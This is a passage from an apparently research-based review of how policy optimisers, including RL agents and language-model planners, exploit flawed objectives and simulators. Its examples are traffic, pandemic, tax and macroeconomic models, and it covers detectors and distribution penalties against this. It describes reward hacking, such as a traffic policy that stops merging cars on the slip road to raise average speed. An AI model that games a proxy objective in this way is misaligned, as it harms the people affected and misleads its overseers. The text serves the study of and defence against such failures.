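| Type of flaw | Proxies tested | True score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
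| Different terms for the same goal | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in too few places | 1 | 1 |

The second row includes the missing political cost. It makes sense that a missing term does more damage than a badly weighted one, because even an underweighted term moves the optimiser in the right direction. But nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rule, and one traffic proxy failed only because it penalised lane changes too lightly.

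In four of the five harmful cases the change was abrupt. In one of these, a traffic task, the optimiser controls some of the cars joining a motorway. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks merged the cars into the traffic, slowing the others a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road and never let them merge. The many cars already on the motorway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, while the commutes of everyone stuck on the slip road grew without limit. In tests of only the smaller networks, the proxy would have appeared to work well.

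Because such shifts come with little warning, Pan and colleagues also set up a detection task for the traffic and pandemic simulators. A detector receives a trusted policy of moderate quality and an unknown policy, and must classify the unknown one as normal or abnormal. The simple detectors they tried compare how often the two policies take each action. Each did little better than guessing on at least one test case, so none was reliable. These detectors also measure difference rather than harm, so they would flag a policy that greatly improved on the trusted one, although finding such improvements is presumably why a government would use an optimiser.

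### Staying close to a known policy

In most of these cases the proxy and the true objective were strongly correlated, and the optimiser hacked the proxy anyway. The definition of hacking in *Correlated Proxies* allows for this, because it requires a correlation only under the base policy, such as current practice. The correlation r is the average product of the proxy and true rewards, after subtracting each reward's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The average covers the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, weighted by how often they occur. Situations that never occur under the base policy don't affect r, so the two rewards can differ there by any amount.

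This leads to a bound on how badly things can go. Measure the gain over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · D) / r

where D measures how far the new policy strays from the situations and actions that are familiar under the base policy. If b is the share of time that the base policy spends on a given situation and action, and p is the new policy's share, D² is the sum of (p − b)²/b over all of them. Statisticians call D² the chi-squared divergence.

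Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy improves the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If D is 2, the true objective must improve by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or about 0.4. If D is 3, the bound is about −0.4, so the true objective could get worse despite the same proxy gain. If the new policy does anything that the base policy never does, such as setting a 100% tax when no rate in the record exceeds 40%, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

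The remedy is to subtract a multiple of D from the proxy during training. Nobody can compute D exactly in a large simulator, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies apart by their situations and actions, and estimated D from its output. They compared this with the penalty that developers of language models commonly use, which depends only on whether the new policy chooses unusual actions in each situation. But small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

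For the pandemic task, the base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies governments used against COVID-19. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs; values closer to zero are better.

| Training objective | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −29.57 |
| Proxy, with the best penalty on unusual actions | −12.20 |
| Proxy, with a chi-squared penalty on unusual situations | −10.68 |
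| Proxy, with a Kullback–Leibler penalty on unusual situations | −10.24 |
| True objective | −2.65 |

The Kullback–Leibler penalty uses a different measure of distance, which rises less steeply for very unfamiliar situations.

In the last row, the control, the same algorithm did well in the same simulator when it had the right objective, so the omitted term caused the fall to −29.57. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes how a policy trained on the proxy alone keeps strict lockdowns in place in this task even when infection rates are low. Pan and colleagues' larger network had kept average restrictions low, so the same omission can lead to quite different behaviour.

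The penalties on unusual situations prevented the damage but closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true objective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that this approach is limited because a strong penalty ties the new policy to the base policy, including its faults, while a weak one leaves room to exploit the proxy. If current practice is poor, no intermediate penalty is likely to produce a very good policy.

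The strength of the penalty also matters a great deal. With the Kullback–Leibler version, a coefficient of 0.012 gave −10.60 and half that gave −58.08. The chi-squared version was less sensitive, with results between −10.68 and −12.59 over a hundredfold range of coefficients. The table shows the best coefficient for each method, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues object that a real user couldn't do this, because nobody has written down the true reward. Choosing the best of fourteen coefficients is also subject to the optimiser's curse. The improvement over the base policy still looks genuine, because every Kullback–Leibler coefficient from 0.012 upwards beat that policy, but I would not read much into the difference between −10.24 and −10.68.

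These experiments can't show how often a finance ministry's objectives would be this badly wrong. *Correlated Proxies* states that its training settings were tuned to make sure hacking would occur without a penalty. That is sensible for testing a remedy, but it means the failures can't be used to estimate how often hacking would occur in practice. Nor can the five harmful proxies out of nine in the study by Pan and colleagues, who designed the proxies themselves.

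### Guarding against the missing term

Two later studies use the same pandemic task to examine what a designer can do without knowing the true objective. Liu and colleagues consider every objective that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, find the one on which the current policy scores lowest, and train the policy to improve on it. The result is again the proxy minus a penalty for unfamiliar situations, but with a somewhat tighter formula. In the example above, with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and D = 2, the new formula raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.38 to 0.41.

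Their policies did better than the earlier method on worst-case objectives and stayed competitive on the true objective. They also tried a version that assumes the designer knows every term that could matter and is unsure only of the weights. This version did best when the assumption held, but its performance declined when the evaluation included terms absent from training. Knowing the full list of terms therefore helps, but a designer who has forgotten political cost doesn't have the full list.

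The worst-case method also depends on detecting when the policy reaches situations that the base policy has not encountered. In the pandemic task, the network that estimates this detected no such situations, but Liu and colleagues concede that it may have missed rare ones.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair the proxy objective instead. They train a policy on the proxy, pair its simulated runs with those of a reference policy, and collect a judgement on which run in each pair is better. They use these judgements to learn a correction to the proxy, then train a new policy on the corrected version and repeat. When the proxy gives the worse run a higher score, the method gives priority to lowering that score over raising the better run's score, because most known cases of hacking involve a proxy that scores something too highly. In the pandemic task, policies trained on the repaired objective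 beat the reference policy, and hacking did not return with further training. In the glucose task, prolonged training eventually made the results worse.

A program, not people, generated the judgements from the true objective, with some random error. In practice, the method would need officials who can look at two simulated pandemics, each 192 steps long, and recognise a cost they forgot to write down. That is easier than listing every cost in advance, and it may work well for something as visible as a needless lockdown, but it would work less well for harm that appears only after the simulated run ends.

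### When the score stops too soon

An objective can also leave out the later years, as the short-horizon score of Dubey and colleagues did. Their score is a loss that the optimiser should make small:

L = Σₕ Σⱼ wⱼ (yⱼ,ₜ₊ₕ − yⱼ*)²

Here yⱼ,ₜ₊ₕ is the simulated value of variable j, such as inflation or output, h quarters ahead, yⱼ* is its target, and wⱼ is its weight. The first sum runs over the quarters the designer chooses to count.

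A hypothetical rate rise shows why that choice matters. Suppose it adds 3 to the loss in each of the first two quarters, while output suffers, and subtracts 2 in each of the next six, as inflation comes down. An optimiser that counts only the first four quarters rejects the rise because it increases the total loss by 2, while one that counts all eight adopts it because it reduces the total by 6. Dubey and colleagues call it "reward-horizon inversion" when an action that plausibly helps in the long run gets a worse short-run score.

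Their evidence comes from actions they chose by hand and scored over a short horizon. Besides the recession cuts described earlier, they tried raising interest rates in stagflation, when inflation is high and output is weak. A rise of 0.05 lowered the loss from 334 to 333 under weights that favour inflation control. A rise of 0.50 increased it from 369 to 378 under standard weights. After a cost-push shock, which raises prices by raising firms' costs, a rise of 0.25 increased the loss from 2,664 to 2,996.

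Dubey and colleagues conclude that whether a rate rise looks good or bad in stagflation depends on the weights. That is plausible, because a rise lowers both inflation and output. But the two stagflation trials differ in the size of the rise as well as in the weights, so either could explain the reversal. The trials also don't demonstrate an inversion, because none of them varies the horizon. A rate cut could also raise the loss in a recession because it is the wrong policy in that model, or because the program applies it with the wrong sign.

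The training reward makes inaction even more attractive. It rises as the loss falls, but it also subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the action. The one helpful action in these trials reduced the loss by about half a per cent, and a modest penalty could cancel that gain. An optimiser that starts out cautious may then never try a larger intervention. Dubey and colleagues call this trap an "inaction ravine".

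They plan to train a small language model on these simulators and compare scores that count one, four, eight and twelve quarters. They also plan to test scores that tolerate small misses around each target. As of October 2026, the tables for the trained models still contained placeholders instead of results.

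## AI planners trained in artificial economies

The policy optimisers in the pandemic and traffic experiments were the only learners in their simulators. Taxpayers also learn, and they may work less or rearrange their income when tax rates change. A simulation that leaves this out is open to the Lucas critique. In 2020, researchers at the software company Salesforce and Harvard University built the AI Economist, a simulated economy in which the workers and a tax-setting planner both learn by RL. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) described the first version, and the journal version of the paper (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) reported results from a revised one.

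### Gather, trade and build

The economy is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four workers, or 40 by 40 with ten. Wood and stone appear at fixed places. Workers can walk, pick up materials, trade them for coins in an open market, or build a house from one unit of wood and one of stone. Builders earn between 10 and 30 coins per house, depending on their skill, and building houses is the only activity that brings new money into the economy. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

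Every action costs effort. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a preprint also called *The AI Economist*, list the costs as 0.21 for moving or gathering, 0.05 for trading and 2.1 for building. The utility of a worker with C coins and a total effort of L is

u = (C^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − L

so each extra coin is worth a little less than the last. Workers train to maximise their own utility. Nobody programs them to specialise, but the least skilled end up gathering and selling materials while the most skilled buy materials and build.

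At the start of each tax year, the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets. Each rate ranges from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, which allows 1.8 billion schedules. The revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner's inputs include what the workers own and earn, but not how skilled they are.

The planner's main objective is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all workers have the same number of coins and 0 if one worker has them all. Suppose two workers have 10 and 30 coins. Equality is 0.5 and productivity is 40, so the planner's score is 20. If a tax leaves them with 18 coins each, productivity falls to 36 but equality rises to 1, so the score rises to 36.

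Multiplying out the formula for four workers gives a simpler expression for the score:

2 × (poorest) + 4/3 × (second poorest) + 2/3 × (second richest) + 0 × (richest)

where each bracket stands for that worker's coins after tax. An extra coin for the richest worker therefore adds nothing to the score. The richest worker's output matters only through the taxes it generates and the materials it pays others to collect. Effort is missing as well, so a schedule that makes everyone work to exhaustion for a few more coins would count as an improvement. A government might accept both features, but the name "equality times productivity" doesn't make them obvious. Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second objective, an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with less money. This one does count effort.

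### Training two learners at once

Training is unstable when both sides learn. A beginner wanders about, pays for every step in effort and rarely finishes a house. If high taxes then take most of what little it earns, it may learn to do nothing at all, and a planner can learn nothing useful from workers who do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties gradually:

1. The workers train alone, without taxes, for 50 million steps. Effort costs little at first and rises to its full price.
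2. Taxes begin, with a ceiling of 10% on every rate. The ceiling rises to 100% over the next 27 million steps.
3. During this period the planner sets its rates largely at random, so the workers experience many different schedules and learn to respond to whatever rates they see.
4. The randomness fades. The planner starts to optimise about 30 million steps into the taxed phase, and both sides go on learning until that phase reaches a billion steps.

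Entropy regularisation produces the random rates in the third step. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For each bracket, it is zero if the planner always picks the same rate and about 3.1 if the planner is equally likely to pick any of its 22 options (21 rates, or leaving the rate unchanged). Adding a multiple of the entropy to the planner's reward favours unpredictable choices, and reducing that multiple lets the planner choose particular rates more consistently.

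Even with these precautions the planner's score swung up and down early in training before it overtook the standard tax systems.

### A check against a known answer

Before trusting the planner in the grid economy, Zheng and colleagues tried it on a problem that economists had already solved. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula in 2001 for the best marginal tax rate at income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)·e(z))

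A higher tax rate at income z discourages people who earn about z and collects money from everyone who earns more. G(z) is the value society places on an extra coin for those higher earners, relative to the average person. a(z) measures how much income is earned around z compared with the number of people above it. e(z) is the elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin. With G = 0.4 and a = 2, an elasticity of 0.3 gives a tax rate of 50%, and an elasticity of 0.9 gives 25%.

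The test economy has a hundred workers with hourly wages between 1.24 and 159.1. Each worker chooses only how many hours to work, and has a utility of after-tax income minus 0.0005 × hours^3.5. Maximising this utility gives an elasticity of about 0.4, so a 10% cut in take-home pay per hour reduces hours by about 4%. No worker's choice affects anyone else's. The Saez formula assumes these conditions, and the planner learned almost the same tax schedule as the formula, with no statistically significant difference in welfare.

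This is good evidence that the training method can find an optimal tax. It does not show whether the grid economy resembles a real one, since a planner that optimises well will do so even in a bad model.

### The gains in the grid economy

The grid economy has no known optimum, so Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal tax schedule, and the Saez formula. The Saez formula usually performed best of the three in the four-worker economy.

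| Objective | Version | Workers | Planner's gain over the Saez formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 2020 | 4 | 16% |
| Equality × productivity | 2022 | 4 | 12% |
| Equality × productivity | 2022 | 10 | 8.6% |
| Weighted utility | 2022 | 4 | 8% |
| Weighted utility | 2022 | 10 | 2% |

Compared with no taxes at all, the 2020 planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

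The formula needs an elasticity, and its results here depend heavily on the value chosen. Zheng and colleagues first estimated it in the usual way, by varying a flat tax and fitting a line to the resulting incomes, and got about 0.87. They then tried a range of values in the formula and found that the simulated economy did best with about 3. They used this better value in the 2022 comparison, so a careless estimate doesn't explain why the formula lost.

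The two values differ largely because the workers trade with each other. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled builder pays it. That builder then buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less even though their own tax rates haven't changed. The Saez formula omits this effect because it treats each worker's response as independent. A policy that is optimal in one model can therefore be mediocre in another, although the second model here is also artificial.

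In the four-worker economy, the planner sets an odd tax schedule, with the highest rates on incomes from 39 to 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets either side. Zheng and colleagues say that the environments are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the learned schedules. Repeated training runs in the same economy produce similar schedules, with a median distance of 0.15 between them, so the shape isn't an accident of one run. The median distance between schedules for different economies or objectives is 0.57. Moving the water on the map or changing which workers start near the wood changes the recommended income tax.

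Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the method adapts to its circumstances, which it does. But if the best schedule depends this much on details with no counterpart in a real economy, such as the water on the map, a finance ministry would have to decide which version of the simulation to trust before it could use the planner's advice. Zheng and colleagues also trained a separate planner for each layout, so the gains don't show how a schedule learned in one layout would perform in another.

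Chance probably contributed little to these gains, because each four-worker figure is an average across ten training runs, using the last 3,000 simulated episodes of each. Averaging does not remove errors built into the economy itself, since they are present in every episode.

### Workers who game the tax

The most skilled workers learned to pay less tax by changing when they earned their money. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. A worker who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 50 on the first hundred and 10 on the second, or 60 in total. If the rates are reversed, the steady earner pays 20 and the irregular one pays 60, so concentrating income in one year increases the tax.

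The simulated workers alternated between high-income and low-income years under the Saez schedule and the learned one, both of which have rates that fall over some range of incomes. They did not do so under the US schedule, where rates only rise. Alternating is easy in this economy because income is the change in a worker's coins over the year. A builder can buy materials in one year, which lowers that year's income, and build with them in the next.

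Nobody programmed this behaviour, which resembles what real taxpayers do with bonuses and capital gains. Like the British banks in section one, the workers are gaming a rule rather than exploiting a model, and the planner's score already includes the lost revenue. Zheng and colleagues found that the learned schedule lost more revenue as gaming increased but still collected more than any of the other schedules.

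However, the workers can game the tax only in ways that the simulation allows. They can't hide income, move abroad, set up a company or stop reporting their trades. Zheng and colleagues state that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the workers adapt along with the policy. That is true for adaptation through the 50 actions a worker can take. For every other kind, the planner is in the same position as the optimiser in section one's tax example.

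### When workers learn too slowly

A planner can also score well because workers haven't yet learned how to respond to its policy. An example using the one-step economy's elasticity of 0.4 illustrates the rough size of the effect. Suppose a planner wants to raise revenue from a flat tax, income would be 100 with no tax, and workers have fully adapted to a 30% rate.

| New tax rate | Revenue while workers keep their old habits | Revenue once they adapt |
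|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26 | 26 |
| 71% | 62 | 43 |
| 90% | 78 | 36 |
| 100% | 87 | 0 |

The best rate is 71%, but a planner that learns from the middle column will choose 100%. That rate scores highly only because workers have not yet learned that working no longer pays.

*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) examines what it takes to avoid this. Parkes also helped design the AI Economist. The paper treats tax design as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the followers then choose their best responses to it. A learning method finds the equilibrium if the followers reach their best response to every policy the leader tries, and the leader's score comes only from play against that best response. The paper concludes that the AI Economist is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium, because it doesn't train the workers to convergence for each tax schedule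 and seems to credit the planner with rewards collected while the workers are still learning.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that an RL leader can fail to learn when its followers respond perfectly and at once, so making the workers respond this way is not a reliable repair. They explain this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. The leader does best by threatening to retaliate against betrayal. But a follower who understands the threat always cooperates, so the leader never has to retaliate and can't learn the threat's value by trial and error.

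Their solution is to question the leader before each game. The followers ask how it would act in various situations, and it answers without receiving any reward before scored play begins. The followers have already trained against many random leaders, so they can respond well as soon as they have the answers. In simple two-player games, this method found the best strategy in about 50,000 steps, while the published results for an earlier method came after 1.28 billion steps. The leader must also behave the same way under questioning as in play. In one of their tests, letting the leader see a step counter made learning fail.

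Gerstgrasser and Parkes call the AI Economist's gradual training schedule a rudimentary form of their own approach, since its workers also face many random policies before the planner starts to optimise. The workers' network also gets 40 updates for every four that the planner gets, with a learning rate three times as high, so the workers should usually keep up with the planner's changes.

Published evidence on slow workers is limited. When Zheng and colleagues let the planner start optimising too early, its score failed to improve, and they attribute this partly to badly trained workers distorting the reward. But nobody reported a planner that profited from such workers. A direct test would be to freeze the final tax schedule, train new workers on it until they stop improving, and see whether the planner's score falls.

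### Successors and their judges

Later projects made the artificial economies larger and closer to the data, or changed the kind of planner. Like the AI Economist, most evaluated the planner's policies in the same simulation used to train it.

TaxAI (2024) is a simulator in which households and a government adapt to each other. Rawat describes a planner for it that treats the population as a continuum of households. The method holds the tax policy fixed and trains the households until they are close to their best response, then holds the households fixed and improves the policy, and repeats these steps. This addresses workers' slow adaptation more directly than the AI Economist did. In TaxAI, the resulting policy produced four times the GDP per person of the Saez formula and nineteen times that of the 2022 US federal schedule.

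No tax reform on record has multiplied a country's output by anything close to nineteen. A ratio this large could mean that the simulated economy collapses under the US schedule, that the planner has found a flaw in the simulator, or that the simulated households respond to taxes far more strongly than real ones. Any of these would be a reason to inspect the simulator before drawing conclusions about taxes.

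EconGym (2025) offers interchangeable environments with households, firms, banks and governments, so researchers can pose many different policy problems, each scored by the environment itself. In *Large Legislative Models* (2024), *LLM Economist* and *TaxAgent* (both 2025), a language model proposes the policies, and the simulation again scores them. A language model starts with some general knowledge of taxes and usually needs fewer trials than RL, which gives it fewer chances to find a flaw in the simulation but doesn't remove the flaw.

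The designers of the AI Economist describe their results as a first step, "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which applies the same approach to pandemic policy, includes a similar disclaimer. In the 2020 version, the designers also tried a learned schedule on human participants.

### The Economic World Model

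The AI Economist's workers learn freely but have almost no connection to data. Its designers did little more than adjust skills and effort costs until incomes roughly matched the US distribution. The households in the Economic World Model, which Mi and colleagues published in November 2026, are tied more closely to data but learn less freely. Mi and colleagues built the model on EconGym and trained its households on 2014 to 2018 records from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which interviews the same families several times. A neural network predicts what a household did at a later interview from what it did at an earlier one, its characteristics and some changes in its circumstances.

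The households' rules stay fixed after training, even when the government changes its policy. The households react to a new tax as the survey families reacted to changes in their own lives. This exposes the simulation to the Lucas critique, which the AI Economist was designed to avoid.

The rest of the economy follows standard equations. Firms produce output Y from capital K and labour L according to Y = Z·K^α·L^(1−α), where Z is productivity. Mi and colleagues used an automated search to set parameters such as α. They tried 512 sets of parameters, simulated 2015 to 2019 three times with each, and kept the set whose simulated paths were closest to the real ones. Then they repeated the simulation with new random draws.

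| Simulated paths | Error with initial parameters | Error with chosen parameters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, the three paths used in the search | 1.87 | 1.03 | 45.1% |
| 2015–2019, five new paths | 1.96 | 1.31 | 33.0% |
| 2020–2025, the test years | 4.45 | 3.70 | 16.8% |

The first two rows cover the same years and data and differ only in their random draws. The chosen parameters were selected partly because they suited the three paths used in the search, so their error rose by more than a quarter on new ones. The initial parameters, which had not been selected for their score, got worse by only about 5%. This is a rare clean measurement of the optimiser's curse in calibration. The further drop in the last row is also partly due to the pandemic, which fell within those years.

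All three percentages describe how well the simulation fits history. None of them measures the quality of a policy.

### Where the extra GDP comes from

In the policy experiments, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek set taxes or pension rules, either with or without first testing them in the simulation. Mi and colleagues ran every comparison five times. They also repeated the experiments with a simulated epidemic that cut hours worked to 88% of their planned level in 2020 and lowered productivity. The table shows how much testing policies in the simulation changed hours worked and GDP by 2025 when the goal was to raise GDP.

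| Policy | Scenario | Hours worked | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | No epidemic | +13.29% | +8.89% |
| Tax | Epidemic | +15.28% | +10.29% |
| Pensions | No epidemic | +3.10% | +2.05% |
| Pensions | Epidemic | +4.07% | +2.69% |

As in section one, the baseline is the same language model working unaided, and the simulation itself scores the results. If the unaided model chose poor taxes, a large gain over it would not mean a large gain over actual US taxes.

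In all four rows the increase in GDP is about two-thirds of the increase in hours. The production equation gives this ratio if the exponent on labour is around two-thirds, a common value, and little else changes. So nearly all of the extra GDP comes from people working longer, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation's prediction of how many hours people work when their taxes fall.

The simulation predicts working hours worse than any other part of household behaviour. For changes in an individual's hours, it is barely more accurate than guessing the average. Its overall distribution of hours is also less accurate than that of consumption, with an overlap of only 78.0%. The network overestimates how many people work, predicting zero or fewer hours for only 7.0% of people, when 24.1% of those in the test data did no paid work.

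Mi and colleagues attribute the longer hours to stronger incentives, since lower taxes let people keep more of what they earn. But the network may have learned only that hours and income rise together in survey records, which they do because people who work longer earn more. It might then predict longer hours whenever take-home income rises, including after a tax cut, even though some people would respond to a tax cut by working less. In the simulation, take-home income rises in 2015 and hours follow in 2016, which is consistent with both explanations. Mi and colleagues caution that their comparisons of household responses "do not by themselves identify causal effects".

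If real people would respond in the same direction as the simulated households but more weakly, the simulation exaggerates the gain from the lower tax but still ranks that tax correctly, which is an ordinary forecast error. Exploitation would require a wrong ranking, which could happen if the simulated households respond in the wrong direction or if the simulation leaves out a real drawback of lower taxes.

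### Hacks or trade-offs

Mi and colleagues also gave the language model two other goals, and GDP fell both times. When the goal was to build up the pension fund, the simulation-guided policy raised the fund's 2025 balance by 87.11% compared with the unaided policy and lowered GDP by 2.47%. When the goal was welfare, final-year welfare rose by 34.40% and GDP fell by 11.11%, as reported in section one. Mi and colleagues present both results as trade-offs between the chosen goal and GDP.

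This seems fair, if limited, for the pension fund. The guided policy raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%, an increase of 86%, and the fund grew by almost exactly the same proportion. That result involved no trick. A government that asked for a bigger fund would get one, predictably at workers' expense.

Mi and colleagues describe the pension fund's balance as a proxy for sustainability, but an unsustainable pension system can also have a large fund. In many countries, workers who contribute more receive higher pensions later. If the score counts contributions made before 2025 but ignores the pensions owed afterwards, a planner can improve the balance by taking on obligations that the score leaves out. Whether this result is a hack depends on those later years, which the reported balance doesn't cover.

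The simulation's welfare formula helps explain why GDP fell under the welfare goal. The formula adds up what households gain from consumption and subtracts the burden of work. People worked 12.39% fewer hours under the higher taxes, which counts in the policy's favour. As section one noted, the result is a failure only if the government also cared about GDP.

The size of the welfare gain is much harder to interpret because utility has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every household's utility would leave every choice unchanged but could turn 34.40% into 3% or 300%, so the percentage is not comparable with the 11.11% loss of GDP. The utility formula is also questionable. Economists usually justify such a formula by showing that people behave as if they were maximising it, but the households in this simulation copy survey behaviour, so their realistic consumption is not evidence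 that the formula measures how well off they are.

Neither result demonstrates reward hacking, because Mi and colleagues, unlike Pan and colleagues, did not specify a true objective separate from the score. They set one objective at a time and reported how another quantity changed. This is useful to a government, but the government must still decide whether the change is acceptable.

### Observed and untested exploitation

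None of these studies found a planner exploiting an error in its simulation. This is weak evidence of safety, because detecting exploitation requires ranking the policies by some means other than the simulation. In the results, a planner that had found a serious flaw would just have an unusually high score, like the one in TaxAI.

The AI Economist's clearest exploitable flaw is its small population. The government shares out tax revenue equally, so with four workers, each gets back a quarter of the tax they pay. A builder who earns 20 coins for a house at a 60% tax rate pays 12 and gets 3 back, keeping 11 coins instead of 8. The 60% tax therefore discourages work only as much as a 45% tax would in a country of millions, where taxpayers get back almost none of their own payment. Training with four workers gives the planner an incentive to set higher rates than a large population would tolerate.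 With ten workers, the refund falls to a tenth. The planner's advantage over the Saez formula was also smaller in that economy, but other differences between the two economies could explain this.

The Economic World Model has a similar weak point in its treatment of public debt. In the borrowing experiment that section one described, the government's debt rises to 180% of GDP by 2018. This leaves firms with 1.475% less productive capital in the older life-cycle model, but their capital doesn't change in the Economic World Model, because the whole fall in investment comes out of inventories. The planners in these experiments controlled only taxes and pensions. If Mi and colleagues let a planner set the level of debt as well, with GDP as the goal, it could borrow heavily without any loss of productive capital, and the extra output would count as a success.

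## Rules optimised in one macroeconomic model and tested in others

Testing a policy in a second model can expose a flaw in the first, as Gertler's model did for the burst of government borrowing. Macroeconomists have tested optimised interest-rate rules this way for decades, and they ran policy optimisers on models of national economies half a century before the Economic World Model.

### Optimal control in the 1970s

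Optimal control came to economics from engineering. By the mid-1970s, economists had applied it to about fifty macroeconomic models, according to Kendrick's *Applications of Control Theory to Macroeconomics* (1976). The models covered at least eight countries, and the largest had more than three hundred equations.

Economists learned about their models as well as about policy from these exercises. *Optimal policies for economic stabilization* (Pindyck, 1973) used a ten-equation model and varied the loss function between runs, for example to force one variable along a chosen path or to favour one policy instrument. Pindyck concluded that the method was useful both for planning policy and for analysing how the model behaves over time. When an optimiser takes a model far from its historical path, an absurd recommendation may be a sign of a faulty equation.

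Policymakers were also interested in optimal control. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, compiled simulations of different policy paths into a book, and some economists wanted to replace it with a single recommended path, calculated using optimal control. Kalchbrenner's *Interim Staff Report* (1976), a confidential report to a subcommittee of the Fed's interest-rate committee, included an overview of the method.

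The British government set up a Committee on Policy Optimisation under R. J. Ball, the principal of the London Business School. According to Hansard's *Committee on Policy Optimisation*, its task was to advise whether the Treasury could and should use optimal control. The committee reported in April 1978. The Treasury's response, recorded in Hansard's *Policy Optimisation*, included three new research posts and a wider role for its panel of academic advisers.

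Ten years later, *Optimal control of stochastic non-linear models*, a Bank of England paper by Hall, Harnett and Stephenson (1988), summarised the main objections in the Ball report: economists were unsure of the correct model, governments found it hard to state a suitable objective, and people change their behaviour when policy changes. The committee had therefore identified two flaws that an optimiser can exploit, a wrong model and a poor objective. The summary omits the further danger that an optimiser will favour policies whose scores depend on the model's errors.

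Hall and colleagues warn of a similar danger. In most models of the time, economists knew the size and direction of the effects of government spending fairly well, but the effects of interest rates, which worked through the exchange rate, were extremely uncertain. An optimiser that ignores this uncertainty "may well exploit the interest rate effects of the model".

They also showed that an optimised plan can give disappointing results even in the model used to produce it. They used the Bank's forecasting model, which had about 600 variables, to choose government spending for 1988 to 1990 that would keep the current account of the balance of payments at zero.

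| Plan | Error in a run without shocks | Error of the average path over 500 runs with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised without shocks | 19.78 | 70.77 |
| Optimised with an allowance for shocks | 78.45 | 11.23 |

The errors are root mean squares. The model is non-linear, so random shocks shift the average outcome instead of cancelling out. An analyst who compared the two plans in a run without shocks would have picked the wrong one.

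### The Lucas critique

The committee's point about changing behaviour already had a famous statement in Lucas's 1976 article. His argument runs as follows:

1. People's decisions depend on what they expect. A firm that expects other prices to rise by 4% will take this into account when it sets its own.
2. Their expectations depend on how the government usually conducts policy.
3. The coefficients of an econometric model summarise the decisions people made under the policies of the past.
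4. A new policy therefore changes the coefficients, and a simulation that keeps the old ones can't predict its effects.

The Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high, provides an example. Suppose that unemployment is

u = 6 − (π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, all in per cent. Unemployment falls below 6% only when inflation is higher than people expected. For years inflation has fluctuated around 2% and people have expected 2%, so analysts who fit a line to the data find u = 8 − π.

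An optimiser then minimises the loss π² + u². At 2% inflation, unemployment is 6% and the loss is 40. The best point on the fitted line is 4% inflation and 4% unemployment, with a loss of 32. When the government adopts this policy, people come to expect 4% inflation and unemployment returns to 6%, which raises the loss to 52.

Recalibrating the model makes the outcome worse. The new data fit the line u = 10 − π, on which the best inflation rate is 5%. The next round gives 5.5%, and the process converges on 6%, where the loss is 72, compared with 36 at zero inflation. In each round, the model fits the latest data and the optimiser forecasts an improvement.

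Lucas argued that the features that make these models good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to their ability to evaluate policies. The fitted line in the example forecasts well as long as people expect 2%.

### Plans that stop being optimal

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government can have an agreed objective, know the effects of its actions, and still fail to achieve the best result. This happens if it makes the best decision in each situation as it arises, because rational people anticipate its decisions and act accordingly.

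In the example, the best lasting policy is zero inflation. But once people expect zero, the government can raise inflation to 3%, which lowers unemployment to 3% and cuts the loss from 36 to 18. People who understand this temptation won't believe a promise of zero inflation. They expect 6%, the only rate at which the government gains nothing from a surprise, and inflation is then 6%. A planner that accounts for expectations but reconsiders its policy every year therefore has the same loss, 72, as the planner that kept refitting the wrong line.

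Economists call this time inconsistency, and it is a reason to optimise a rule once and then keep to it. The leader in Gerstgrasser and Parkes's tax game also commits to a strategy before the followers respond. The commitment has to be believable, though, and modellers usually just assume that it is.

### Models built to escape the critique

The usual reply to Lucas is to model what policy doesn't change, such as what households want and what firms can produce, and to work out again how people would behave under each policy. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes an early version of this approach, which kept two existing models of the US economy but let people's expectations adjust rationally to each policy for money growth. DSGE models apply the approach in full. In the Phillips-curve example, such a model would include the term for expected inflation,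 and an optimiser choosing a lasting inflation rate would choose zero.

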